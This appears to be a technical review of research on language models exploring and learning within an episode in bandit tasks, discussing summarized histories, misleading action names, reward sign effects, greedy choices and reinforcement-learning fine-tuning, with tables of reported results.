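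Their figures for the least-chosen arm suggest why. The scores must be multiplied by the number of arms, as in the 2024 experiment, because with five arms the least-chosen arm's plain share could never exceed 20%. With a summary, Flash's score fell from 10.2% after 100 rounds to 1.1% after 1,000, almost exactly as it would if the least-chosen arm got no further tries after round 100. Pro sampled the arms fairly evenly at first, scoring 79% after 100 rounds against UCB's 82%, then largely stopped checking the ones that had started badly. By round 100, its least-chosen arm had already received about three quarters of all the tries it would ever get. In a task with twenty arms, a score of 79% at that point means about four tries of that arm, which is far too few to tell a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.4.

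The paper describes its bandit tasks inconsistently, so it is hard to tell whether Flash did better than chance. The main description and an appendix table give 5 or 20 arms, but the description of the evaluation gives 10 or 30, which are the numbers of films in the contextual tasks. The length of the five-armed tasks is also unclear. The UCB runs used as training data lasted 300 rounds with five arms, but the appendix gives 1,000 rounds for the tasks with rewards of 0 or 1. Example code on *BanditBench*, the PyPI download page for the benchmark's software, also creates a five-armed task with 1,000 rounds.

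The figures seem to average over tasks with 5 and 20 arms, all 1,000 rounds long. If so, random choice would find the best arm 12.5% of the time, slightly more often than Flash did with a summary. But UCB's figures don't fit an even mix of the two sizes. In such a mix, its least-chosen score of 82% after 100 rounds would leave at most 29% of choices for the best arm, whereas the table gives 32.7%. Because of this mismatch, Flash's flat trend is more reliable evidence than the exact percentages.

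Nie and colleagues also fitted a curve to each system's regret:

f(T) = λ (log T)^α / Δ + βT + λ₂.

Here Δ is the gap between the best and second-best arms, and the other constants come from the fit. If β is above zero, regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds, so the system never settles on the best arm. A good learner should have a β of zero and a small α. A small α matters even when β is zero, because with an α of about 6.5 the first term would double between rounds 500 and 1,000, as linear regret would.

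By this measure, the Gemma models had linear regret with nearly every method, while Pro came close to the slower growth of a good algorithm when it had a summary or UCB's terms. Fewer systems came close in the hard tasks. Pro's result is hard to reconcile with its best-arm choices. In the tasks with rewards of 0 or 1, every wrong arm adds the same regret per round, so regret grows linearly once the share of best-arm choices stops rising. Pro's share hardly rose after round 250. It may have kept learning in some of the easier tasks, but an average over all of them would not show this.

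### Demonstrations and fine-tuning on UCB's choices

Nie and colleagues also tried to teach the models to explore. In one method, they put five examples from UCB's runs into the prompt. Each example contained a history and the option that UCB chose next. The model then read its own history and chose an option.

Examples with condensed histories raised Flash's win rate to 50.2%, from 34.8% with a summary alone, while examples with raw histories made no difference. The paper labels the condensed histories as summaries in some places and as UCB's terms in others. Pro did worse with examples in either format, falling from 45.5% to 39.1% with raw histories and from about 60% to 56.4% with condensed ones. In the contextual tasks, Pro fell from 64.3% to 25.0% with examples. According to the appendix, those examples lacked LinUCB's terms, so a mismatch with Pro's own history may have caused the drop.

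They hypothesize that the examples disrupted Pro's chain of thought. This is doubtful for the raw histories, since the sample prompts in that format forbid any explanation. Whatever the cause, the stronger model did not necessarily make better use of the examples.

The other method was fine-tuning, which adjusted Flash's weights so that, given a history from one of UCB's runs, it became more likely to make UCB's next choice. The tests used bandits with different option names and rewards, or film users Flash had not seen in training. Training on raw histories from the hardest kind of bandit task gave a win rate of 65.6%, the highest of any language-model system and more than twice Flash's original 27.7%. Raw histories from the easiest kind gave 54.5%, while condensed histories from the hardest kind gave only 28.3%.

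In the contextual tasks, by contrast, Flash did better with LinUCB's terms than with raw histories. Its win rate was 28.6% after training on raw histories and 89.3% when it had the terms in both training and the test, close to LinUCB's own 96.4%. Training had taught Flash to use LinUCB's estimates very well, but when the researchers withheld them in the test, its win rate was 28.6%, the same as after training on raw histories.

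### Who does the estimating

Once the prompt includes UCB's two terms for each option, one line of code could replace the language model and reproduce UCB by adding the terms and picking the option with the highest total. The surrounding program keeps the record, updates the estimates after every reward and calculates which options need more testing. A model that does well with this help has shown that it can act on supplied values. That is useful in a product, but it is weak evidence that the model can learn from its own results, because the program has done most of the learning. Nie and colleagues compare the help to a model calling an external tool for the statistics.

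Even when given UCB's terms, Pro chose the best arm in only 26% of the last 500 rounds. The program had already done the counting and averaging, so Pro must have used the numbers poorly. The prompt may be partly responsible, since the samples label one number "exploration bonus" and the other "exploitation value" without telling the model to add them.

A model given only a summary must still decide how much weight to give a small number of tries, so its success is some evidence of how well it explores, but not of how well it reads a log. This distinction still matters because current research still uses summaries. For example, the bandit prompt in *DORA Explorer* (2026), a method for improving exploration without training, gives the model a count and an average for each of five buttons.

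Flash's 65.6% after training on raw histories is better evidence of within-episode learning than Pro's 60.0% with a summary, even though the two rates are close. No program computed anything for Flash during the test. It had learned a general way of exploring from UCB's choices, but the names and rewards were new, so it had to work out the best option from the run itself. However, Flash needed this special training and still fell well short of UCB.

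Comparing a raw history with a summarized one is also complicated because the summary both adds averages and removes the list of individual results. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the list. An agent choosing candidates to test could always consult a statistical tool, but in one condition the researchers removed its earlier results from the prompt, so it could learn from them only through the tool. The effect on its scores was mixed across datasets. Without the list, the agent chose candidates about as uncertain as those Thompson sampling picks, whereas with the list it stayed closer to what it had already tested. Some of the benefit of a summary may therefore come from hiding the individual results, which can draw a model back to familiar options.

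Newer models probably need less help with the arithmetic, as GPT-5-mini's perfect score on raw histories suggests. In contextual bandits, Harris and Slivkins found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed the most promise at exploiting the recorded history, but were often too slow or expensive for practical use. Cost also limits testing. PyPI lists a maximum cost of about $83 to run one Gemini 1.5 Flash agent through all 16 bandit tasks, and about $16,700 for o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model.

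### Summaries in tasks with many states

A plain bandit is easy to summarize because every round presents the same situation. In most agent tasks, an action's effect depends on the state when the agent takes it. For example, an install command that reads from a local disk works if the disk is connected and fails otherwise. Its average success rate across both cases doesn't show whether it will work in either one.

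Keeping a separate average for every combination of state and action helps little when there are many combinations. With 50 states and 20 actions there are 1,000 combinations, and a run of 200 steps can cover at most a fifth of them. Most entries would be empty or contain a single result, so the summary would be about as long as the log and no easier to use. Krishnamurthy and colleagues raise this problem for contextual bandits with many possible inputs and for bandits with many arms.

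A shorter summary has to treat some states as alike, and someone has to decide which ones. LinUCB could do this in the film tasks because Nie and colleagues had built the ratings as weighted sums of five numbers, which is the structure LinUCB assumes. Servers aren't built to fit that assumption. If a programmer decides that the error message and the state of the disk are what matter, the programmer has done much of the diagnosis before the agent starts work.

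Delayed effects are harder to summarize. Connecting the disk installs no library, so its immediate reward is zero, and a table of average rewards would rank it among the useless actions. To credit the action, the summary would need to record what it made possible later, which requires some model of how the task works.

For such tasks, agents usually keep something closer to the full log. *AgentOCR* (2026), which proposes a way to compress agents' histories, defines the history as the whole sequence of observations and actions and points out that it often becomes too long to process easily. One alternative is to let the model write its own notes as it goes. The model then has to do the estimating itself again, and it also decides what to leave out. If it notes that the local disk works but not that it had to connect the disk first, it cannot recover that condition at a later step where it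 has only the notes.

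## What models learn from rewards and from the names of actions

A language model can also learn a lot from rewards when no program counts or averages them. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, sorted bank customers' questions into categories. Its accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2% with no change to its weights and no worked examples. The only feedback was a message after each answer saying whether it was right or wrong.

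### Classification as a bandit

The bank questions come from Banking77, a dataset with 77 labels, such as "declined transfer". Monea and colleagues hid the correct labels, which a classifier normally learns from, and used them only to check the model's answers. In each step, the model reads a new question and picks a label, and a program tells it in words whether the label was correct.

This is a contextual bandit, with the question as the input, the labels as the arms and a reward of 1 or 0. A correct answer to one question about a declined transfer helps the model answer the next one. The four other datasets have between 6 and 150 labels. Each run lasted 5,000 or 10,000 steps, and every 500 steps the researchers measured accuracy on 500 separate test questions. The model answered with only a label, so it could not reason in writing.

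They compared three ways of building the prompt.

In the **Naive** method, the program adds every step and its feedback to the prompt, whether the step was right or wrong. When the prompt is full, after about 1,670 steps on Banking77, the program drops the oldest steps.

Naive+ keeps only the steps with correct answers. With no record of a mistake, the model would probably repeat it on the next similar question. To avoid this, the researchers raised the temperature to 2, which made the model's choices more random. At low temperatures, accuracy levelled off early.

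**Stochastic.** The program again keeps only the correct answers, but it includes each one in a new prompt with a probability of 10%. Qwen2.5-7B had answered 5,726 questions correctly by the end of its Banking77 run, so a prompt by then contained about 570 examples on average. Different examples can lead the model to different guesses, which gives its answers some variety at an ordinary temperature of 1.

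The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at the start and end of each run. For the last column, the researchers gave the model as many correctly labelled examples as the prompt could hold.

| Dataset (labels) | Naive | Naive+ | Stochastic | Supplied examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (77) | 6.4 → 17.4% | 7.0 → 57.2% | 6.2 → 72.2% | 86.2% |
| CLINC150 (150) | 15.4 → 10.8% | 13.8 → 80.2% | 15.4 → 83.8% | 96.0% |
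| NLU (68) | 21.6 → 23.0% | 24.8 → 78.8% | 20.8 → 74.8% | 87.4% |
| TREC-fine (50) | 14.6 → 1.4% | 12.2 → 53.6% | 14.4 → 70.4% | 81.2% |
| TREC (6) | 43.0 → 29.2% | 37.2 → 66.4% | 44.0 → 80.6% | 88.0% |

Naive left the model worse than it started on three of the five datasets, and did the same to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Naive+ worked well but had sudden dips, while Stochastic was generally steadier. Larger models learned more. With Stochastic on Banking77, the smallest Qwen2.5 model finished at 36.4% and the largest at 79.4%.

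### Why failures in the prompt hurt

A correct answer shows which of the 77 labels fits a question, while a wrong answer rules out only one label. About 15 of every 16 answers were wrong at the start of the Banking77 run, so Naive filled the prompt with questions paired with wrong labels, and language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts.

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency on programming problems. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier attempts at a problem and counted how often the model wrote a program with the same structure as the worst or the best attempt.

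| What the prompt contained | Repeats of the worst attempt | Repeats of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The scores had an effect in the right direction, but the model was still more than three times as likely to write the worst program after seeing it with its low score as it was without seeing it. An agent with a long list of failed commands in its prompt may similarly become more likely to repeat them.

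Monea and colleagues suggest that models may learn from mistakes only when they reason about them explicitly. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that failed attempts can stay in the prompt. The researchers showed a model all of its earlier attempts at a task, with a numerical score for each, and report that its answers improved from round to round. In one task, the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24 and wrote out its steps.

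However, in one version of the method the prompt alternated between instructions to try something different and instructions to build on the best attempts, so the model did not have to decide when to explore. In the Game of 24, the model also scored its own attempts. Those scores contain no information from outside the model, so the improvement may mean only that the model is better at checking solutions than at finding them. This objection doesn't apply to the reported gains over other methods in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments.

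The number of options also matters. If an agent knows two ways to install a library and one returns an error, it can infer that it should try the other. Naive's poor results with dozens of labels are not evidence that a model would fail to make this simple inference.

### How much of the learning is the model's own

With Naive+ and Stochastic, the program uses the reward to keep only correct answers in the prompt, so the feedback there is always positive and the model can ignore it. The model then learns from correct examples, which earlier research had shown it could do. Monea and colleagues reply that the method still differs from ordinary in-context learning because the model has to find the correct answers itself. That difference is real, but the program also helps find them by adding the randomness that leads to new guesses.

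Their experiments with altered feedback make it possible to estimate the size of each contribution. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's final accuracy.

| Steps and feedback in the prompt | Banking77, Naive | Banking77, Stochastic | CLINC150, Naive | CLINC150, Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 64.8% | 66.0% | 83.6% | 81.4% |
| Successes and failures | 18.4% | 45.8% | 17.0% | 58.2% |
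| Both, with 10% of the feedback wrong | 17.4% | 39.4% | 14.6% | 58.6% |
| Both, with all feedback inverted | 9.8% | 28.2% | 9.8% | 44.8% |
| Both, with no feedback | 3.4% | 30.8% | 5.6% | 38.8% |
| Failures only | 6.0% | 21.4% | 8.2% | 20.8% |

Monea and colleagues describe the gains without rewards, or with inverted ones, as negligible, which is true of Naive but not of Stochastic. Stochastic started at 17.2% on Banking77 and 24.6% on CLINC150, and it gained about 14 points on each without rewards. With inverted rewards, it gained 11 points on Banking77 and 20 on CLINC150. Seeing typical questions and the labels in use evidently helps, even if nothing in the prompt indicates which answers were right.

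On Banking77, Stochastic gained 49 points with successes only. About 14 of those points appeared without feedback. True feedback on both successes and failures added another 15, which is the best estimate of how much the model gained from reading the feedback itself. Removing the failures added the last 20. The same calculation for CLINC150 gives 14, 19 and 23 points. This division is rough because each figure seems to come from a single run, though the standard error of a test on 500 questions is only about two points.

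Kwon and colleagues found that feedback mattered even less. On programming problems and in ScienceWorld, Qwen-3.5-9B did better with its earlier attempts in the prompt than without them. The improvement was about the same whether the attempts came with true scores, random scores or no scores. Inverted scores made it do slightly worse on the programming problems, but its results stayed well above those of a model that saw no earlier attempts.

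They also tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with a fixed set of five earlier attempts per problem. Attempts with true scores led to better results than all three alternatives (no attempts, random scores and inverted scores) in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. This count may understate how useful rewards are, because a tie between true and random scores counts against rewards even though the model may have had no room to improve. In 213 of the combinations, showing the attempts with true scores brought no improvement over showing no attempts.

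Song and colleagues, by contrast, report that performance dropped when they left out the rewards. The two groups used different models and prompts, and the disagreement remains unresolved. Feedback mattered more in the classification tasks, perhaps because a model told that its label is correct can use that label for similar questions, whereas a program that passes 60% of its tests could have many different faults.

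The clearest evidence of within-episode learning comes from runs in which Monea and colleagues replaced every label with the word "label" and an arbitrary number. With Naive+ and no worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 2.0% to 45.4% on Banking77 and from 0.8% to 27.6% on CLINC150. They report no improvement when they removed the rewards. Nothing in the training text could link a question about a declined transfer to an arbitrary number, so the model must have used information from the run.

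The program still removed the failures. It also restricted what the model could write, presumably to the valid labels, since the model could hardly have guessed a valid number otherwise.

Meaningless labels make the first successes rare. Random guesses among 150 labels would be right about 67 times in 10,000 steps, less than once per label. With TREC's six labels, one random guess in six would be right, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.0%. Meaningful names make early successes more common because the model can often guess which label fits. With Stochastic on Banking77, Qwen2.5-7B finished at 72.2% with the real names and 20.8% with the meaningless ones.

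### Names that point to the wrong arm

Names help only if they are accurate. Austin and colleagues tested misleading names in the earlier three-armed bandit, with the same three models (Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). In the main version, the arms always give rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with ten rounds per run.

The arms had three kinds of meaningful names. Rank names ran from "Highest Reward" to "Lowest Reward", and sentiment names were words such as "excellent" and "awful". World-knowledge names described real things, such as clothes for a user in a cold climate. When the names were helpful, the best arm had the best-sounding one. Misleading names were made by swapping the names of the best and worst arms. The task was either a plain bandit, a choice between fields to farm, or a choice of clothes to recommend.

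The results are normalized regret, the regret divided by the regret of always choosing the worst arm, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A learner that tries each arm once and then stays with the best loses 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 out of a possible 500, which gives 0.15, the same score as UCB.

| Names and scenario | Qwen3-32B, helpful | Qwen3-32B, misleading | OLMo-3.1-32B, helpful | OLMo-3.1-32B, misleading | Gemini, helpful | Gemini, misleading |
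|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, bandit | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Sentiment, bandit | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| World knowledge, clothing | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

With random strings as arm names, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.16 in the bandit scenario. With helpful rank names, its regret was 0.00, better than UCB's, but this involved no learning because the model chose the arm called "Highest Reward" in every round. With misleading rank names, it tried only 1.7 of the three arms on average, and its regret rose to 0.79.

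Ten runs are few, and Austin and colleagues say firm statistical claims would need more. But a run's score lies essentially between 0 and 1, so an average of 0.79 over ten runs has a standard error of at most about 0.14. So the difference from UCB is too large to be explained by chance. Gemini's 0.27 with misleading rank names could be due to chance. Its 0.56 in the clothing scenario is more reliable, because Gemini scored between 0.49 and 0.53 in five other versions with noisy or smaller positive rewards.

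Trusting the names may have been reasonable. "Highest Reward" reads like information from whoever wrote the task, and a model that receives 25 can't know that another arm gives 75 without trying it. With only ten rounds, a person might do the same. The rank-name results therefore measure both how much the models trusted the prompt and how well they learned. Still, trying another arm once would have used only one round, and the prompt said that the average rewards were unknown.

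The objection has less force in one clothing run, where Austin and colleagues print Gemini's reasoning. The user needed a shirt for a cold climate, and the best arm was a tank top. Gemini had already received 25 for a flannel shirt and 50 for a midweight T-shirt, so it had evidence that warmer clothes did not earn more. But it dismissed the untried tank top as "a poor candidate for exploration" because of the cold. In the next round it chose the flannel shirt again, reasoning that flannel suited the climate better and had been tried only twice.

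That second argument is the rationale in UCB for returning to an arm with few tries. Gemini applied it to the flannel shirt, which had given a reward of 25 both times, but not to the tank top, which it had never tried. One printed run can't show how common this is. A model's written reasoning is also not always what produced its choice, though the choices in this run fit the reasoning.

More arms may make the problem worse. With five arms and misleading rank names, Gemini's regret in the bandit scenario rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three arms on average. Some increase is unavoidable because trying five arms takes more rounds. But if the five rewards were evenly spaced, trying each arm once would give a regret of only 0.25, so the extra rounds don't explain most of the 0.60.

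### Why negative rewards prompt exploration

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, so that the arms gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75. This didn't change the gaps between the arms or the best strategy, but the models explored much more. With misleading rank names in the bandit scenario, Qwen3-32B now tried all three arms in every run, and its regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17. OLMo-3.1-32B's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.28.

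Another test isolated the effect of the reward's sign. The researchers fixed the model's first choice as the arm with the most attractive name, set the reward to a value between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then switched arms. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B switched far more often when the reward was negative, with an abrupt change around zero. The size of the reward had no consistent effect. Gemini reacted to the sign only in the clothing scenario with world-knowledge names.

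Austin and colleagues think the models interpret rewards on a familiar scale. In most text, a negative score means something went wrong, while a positive one suggests things are going reasonably well. A single result doesn't show whether 25 is good or bad, so a model that has seen only one may rely on its sign.

The server agent gets an error message when its install command fails, and the message works like a negative reward because it is a clear signal to try something else. If the command succeeds but takes ten minutes per library, the agent gets no such signal. It may never look for a faster method, even if installing from the local disk would take seconds.

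The sign of the rewards did not always outweigh the action names. In the clothing scenario with misleading world-knowledge names, Qwen3-32B's regret was still 0.46 when all rewards were negative.

### Whether warnings helped

Austin and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. The first warned that the names might be misleading and unrelated to the rewards. The second kept the warning and added an instruction to explore. The table gives the regret for rank names in the bandit scenario (Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B) and for world-knowledge names in the clothing scenario (Gemini).

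| Model and names | No addition | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, misleading | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, helpful | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, misleading | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, helpful | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Gemini, misleading | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Gemini, helpful | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The warning alone was enough for Gemini but not for the other two models. Adding the instruction brought all three fairly close to UCB's 0.15, but they lost the advantage that helpful names had given them. With the instruction, the models also no longer had to work out for themselves that they should explore, which was part of what the experiment tested.

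With misleading names and both additions, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B mostly followed the rewards after the early rounds, even though the best arm was still called "Lowest Reward". OLMo-3.1-32B's regret was 75 points in the first three rounds, exactly what a model would lose by trying each arm once. In the remaining seven rounds it lost only 10 more points, out of a possible 350. Qwen3-32B lost 92.5 points in the first three rounds and 30 in the remaining seven.

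In these runs, the names hurt performance mainly by keeping the models from trying the other arms. Monea and colleagues overcame a similar obstacle by using random choices, which led their models to labels they would otherwise not have tried. Feedback from those attempts could then produce large gains, even when the labels were meaningless.

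## Greedy choices and the effect of training

Models leave arms untried even when the arms' names carry no information about the rewards. For *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues measured how many of a bandit's arms three Gemma 2 models tried, investigated why they left some untried, and trained two of the models to do better.

### Arms the models never tried

The models, which have about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B), played the button task from BanditBench for 50 rounds with a raw history. Each button's average reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and in the main version every reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

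With 10 buttons and chain of thought, the 2B model tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the two larger models tried 65%. Without chain of thought, all three tried about 25%. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried 45%. After the first ten rounds, the models hardly ever tried a new button.

Schmied and colleagues call this greediness, but it is more extreme than the greedy algorithm described earlier, which tries every arm once before settling on one. The models settled on one after trying only a few. The arms' names affected exploration here too. When the arms had numbers instead of colours, the 27B model tried almost 90% of 10 arms and 60% of 20, perhaps because numbers have an obvious order to work through.

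Skipping arms lowers reward by less than these percentages suggest. If the arms' average rewards are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best of n arms has an expected average reward of n/(n + 1). This is 0.91 for all 10 arms and about 0.87 for six or seven, so a model that found the best of six or seven would lose about 0.04 per round compared with always choosing the best of all 10. A model that tried only two or three arms would lose about 0.20 per round.

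With 20 arms, skipping some can even increase total reward. For a model that has tried nine arms, trying the other 11 once each would lose about 11 × 0.45 = 5 in reward. It would raise the best available average by only about 0.05, which adds at most 2 over the rest of a 50-round run. The 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB with 20 arms, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the short runs.

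### Copying the most frequent choice

When a model has chosen the same arm for 40 rounds, its prompt repeats that arm's name many times, and the repetition alone may lead the model to choose it again. To test this, Schmied and colleagues generated short histories of random choices, repeated the last choice up to 100 times, and measured the probability the model gave to each of 10 arms. They counted a choice as frequency bias only if the most frequent arm did not also have the best rewards.

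The 2B model copied the most frequent arm 96% of the time. The 27B model did so 14% of the time and tended to pick the arm with the best rewards instead. Schmied and colleagues think the bias toward frequent arms comes from pretraining on ordinary text, where a line that has appeared fifty times in a row will probably appear again.

Copying of this kind would produce the long runs on one button that GPT-4 showed in 2024 when given a raw history. A summary would remove the cause, since it lists each button only once. However, this explanation is only a guess, because the 27B model showed little of this copying and GPT-4 was a stronger model.

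### The right calculation and the wrong choice

Schmied and colleagues tested whether the models explored too little because they could not work out how a good learner would choose. They told the 27B model to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate every arm's score and use the scores to choose an arm. The model played 64 bandits for 50 rounds each. A calculation counted as correct if it gave the highest score to the same arm as a real UCB calculation, even if the scores themselves were wrong.

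By this standard, 87% of the calculations were correct (the appendix gives 89%). When the calculations were correct, the model chose the arm with the highest score only 21% of the time. It made what Schmied and colleagues call the greedy choice, the arm with the highest score among those it had already tried, 58% of the time. The paper's introduction gives this second figure as 64% without explaining the difference. With either figure, greedy choices were about three times as common as the best ones.

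If the model has already tried the arm with the highest UCB score, choosing that arm counts as the best choice. A choice can therefore count as greedy only when the highest score belongs to an untried arm. UCB gives untried arms an infinite score, so whenever the model made a greedy choice, it passed over at least one arm it had never tried.

For example, in one printed response, the model had pressed blue four times, green seven times and no other button after eleven rounds. It calculated scores of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, with both bonuses about a third too low. It wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores and that it would explore them later, but then stated that green had the highest score and chose it.

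The arithmetic mistakes in this response did not affect whether it counted as correct, because while any arm is untried, the model only has to recognize that untried arms should be chosen first. The 87% therefore overstates how well the model can calculate, and the test provides little evidence on whether the model would act on a close comparison between two arms it had tried.

The model had every fact it needed but failed to put them together, so it reached the wrong conclusion. The response therefore also does not quite fit the usual description of a gap between knowing and doing, in which a model reaches the right conclusion and then acts against it.

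*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports that such gaps remain the main source of error in every strong system tested on its benchmark, including a reasoning model. The causes varied between systems and situations. Some errors came from a failure to combine facts, as in the UCB example, and others from irrelevant cues or a poor choice of the next sub-goal. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents in grid worlds described in text. They estimated the agents' beliefs from the agents' reports and internal activity, and found that these beliefs were often more reliable than the agents' behaviour.

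The size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the test. *PaperGuide* (2026), which presents a small agent for reading research papers, includes a similar test with three arms. Qwen2.5-7B, the agent's base model, identified the best arm in 13.7% of steps and chose it in 41.6% of those. Guessing among three arms would be right a third of the time, so the 13.7% may partly reflect answers in an unusable format. After training, the model identified the best arm in 16.5% of steps and chose it in 50.3% of those. Poor calculation was a bigger obstacle for this model than failure to act on a correct calculation.

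### Forcing the first try

Schmied and colleagues also tested seven aids to exploration on bandits with 10 arms. These included choosing at random in 10% of rounds, summarizing the history, asking the model to correct its first answer, and sampling 16 answers instead of one. The best results came from the simplest aid, which made the model try every arm once at the start of a run and then let it choose freely. With it, the 27B model almost matched UCB.

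The main weakness is therefore in deciding to try something untested. Once the prompt contained a result for every arm, the 27B model could pick out promising arms from the raw history. It could read results just as well before, but it had none for a third of the arms.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what happens after the first tries, because a model could be greedy from then on, never returning to an arm that started badly, and still nearly match UCB over 50 rounds. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran greedy and UCB on a five-armed bandit with similar noise. Both averaged a reward of 0.91 per round over 50 rounds, although greedy permanently abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its runs.

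Forcing a first try of each option also requires a list of the options. A bandit prompt names every arm, but the agent repairing a server has to think of possible remedies itself. A program can make it try the local disk only if someone has already thought of that option.

### Training on rewards, step by step

The models in these tests had not been trained to solve bandit tasks. Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that responses followed by high rewards become more likely. The training repeats four steps.

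1. The model plays 16 bandits for 50 rounds each, taken from a pool of 512 so that it cannot simply memorize the best arms. In every round it writes some reasoning and then a choice.
2. A program carries out the choice and records the reward. A response without a valid choice costs the model 5 points.
3. For each response, the program adds up the rewards from that round to the end of the run and subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the usual total. The difference is called the advantage, A.
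4. The program changes the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This applies to the written reasoning as well as the choice.

Large changes based on a few lucky runs could ruin the model, so the last step uses a clipped update. Let r be the probability of a response under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The training maximizes the average of

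min[ r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A ],

where clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) replaces any value of r outside that range with the nearer limit. If A is 2 and the response has become 50% more likely, the two terms are 3 and 2.4, and the formula uses 2.4. Making the response more likely still would not raise that figure, so the incentive ends at an increase of 20%. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

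This training can in principle reward exploration because the advantage includes later rewards. A try that reveals a better arm gets credit for what the model earns from that arm afterwards. In practice the signal is weak, because finding an arm early in a run that is better by 0.1 adds only about 5 points over the remaining rounds, while noise alone shifts the total by about 7.

### What the training changed

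After 30,000 updates, the share of arms the 2B model tried had risen by 12 percentage points in tasks with 10 arms and by 13 points in tasks with 20, although after 10,000 updates the model was exploring less than before training. Regret fell for both models. Frequency bias also weakened. The 2B model's share of copied choices fell from 70% to 35% in histories with up to ten repetitions, but stayed high in histories with many repetitions.

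Adding one point of reward for the first try of each arm had a larger effect. The model then tried about 70% of the arms, compared with about 50% after ordinary training, and its regret moved closer to UCB's. One point equals the largest possible gap between two arms' average rewards, so the bonus made the value of a first try much easier to detect.

The largest gains came in Tic-tac-toe, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The 2B model's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against an opponent that moved at random. It rose from −0.95 to 0 against a strong search program, so the model mostly drew instead of losing. The trained model scored only 0.45 against the random opponent when the prompt did not list the legal moves.

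The whole Tic-tac-toe board is visible and the rules never change, so the model could store good moves in its weights during training and use them in every later game. The gains in Tic-tac-toe are therefore not evidence that the model learns within an episode. The bandit gains are different because each new bandit has its own best arm, which the model must find during the run.

Chen and colleagues looked more closely at what models learn from such training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on five-armed bandits with 50 rounds, using a summarized history, and tested it over 300 rounds. One version learned from the rewards, while another received a point whenever it made the same choice as UCB. The table shows suffix failures from round 150.

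| Learner | Average reward | Best-arm rounds | Greedy rounds | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 5% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 25% |
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0% |
| Trained on rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 5% |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 9% |

After either kind of training, the model performed about as well as UCB in runs six times as long as those it was trained on. The trained models also did well on bandits with a different kind of reward, although models trained on UCB's worked calculations sometimes made errors with negative numbers when their training data had contained none.

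However, the trained models were more likely than the untrained model to abandon the best arm. With 64 runs per learner, 9% is six runs. The difference from the untrained model's zero runs is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference from UCB's three could easily be.

The model trained to match UCB changed the algorithm. In 98% of its written reasoning, it used a bonus that depended only on how often it had tried the arm. UCB's bonus also grows slowly with the total number of rounds, which brings it back to neglected arms. Without that growth, the model could drop an arm for good after a few bad results. This rarely matters over 50 rounds, and late in a run UCB itself mostly picks the arm with the best average, so the model could collect most of its points by doing the same.

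### Training a model to learn within an episode

An older line of research taught transformers to explore by training them on records of learning instead of rewarding good choices. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved its complete learning history for each one. It then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the history so far. Since the actions improve along each history, the transformer can predict them well only if it also improves as its prompt grows. The transformer learned new tasks with no change to its weights, and needed less experience than the algorithm that had produced the data.

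Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained their decision-pretrained transformer to predict the best action from a set of past interactions with a task. The transformer also learned to explore, although it was not explicitly trained to do so. When several arms could still be the best, the optimal prediction gives each arm its probability of being the best, and choosing an arm at random according to those probabilities amounts to Thompson sampling.

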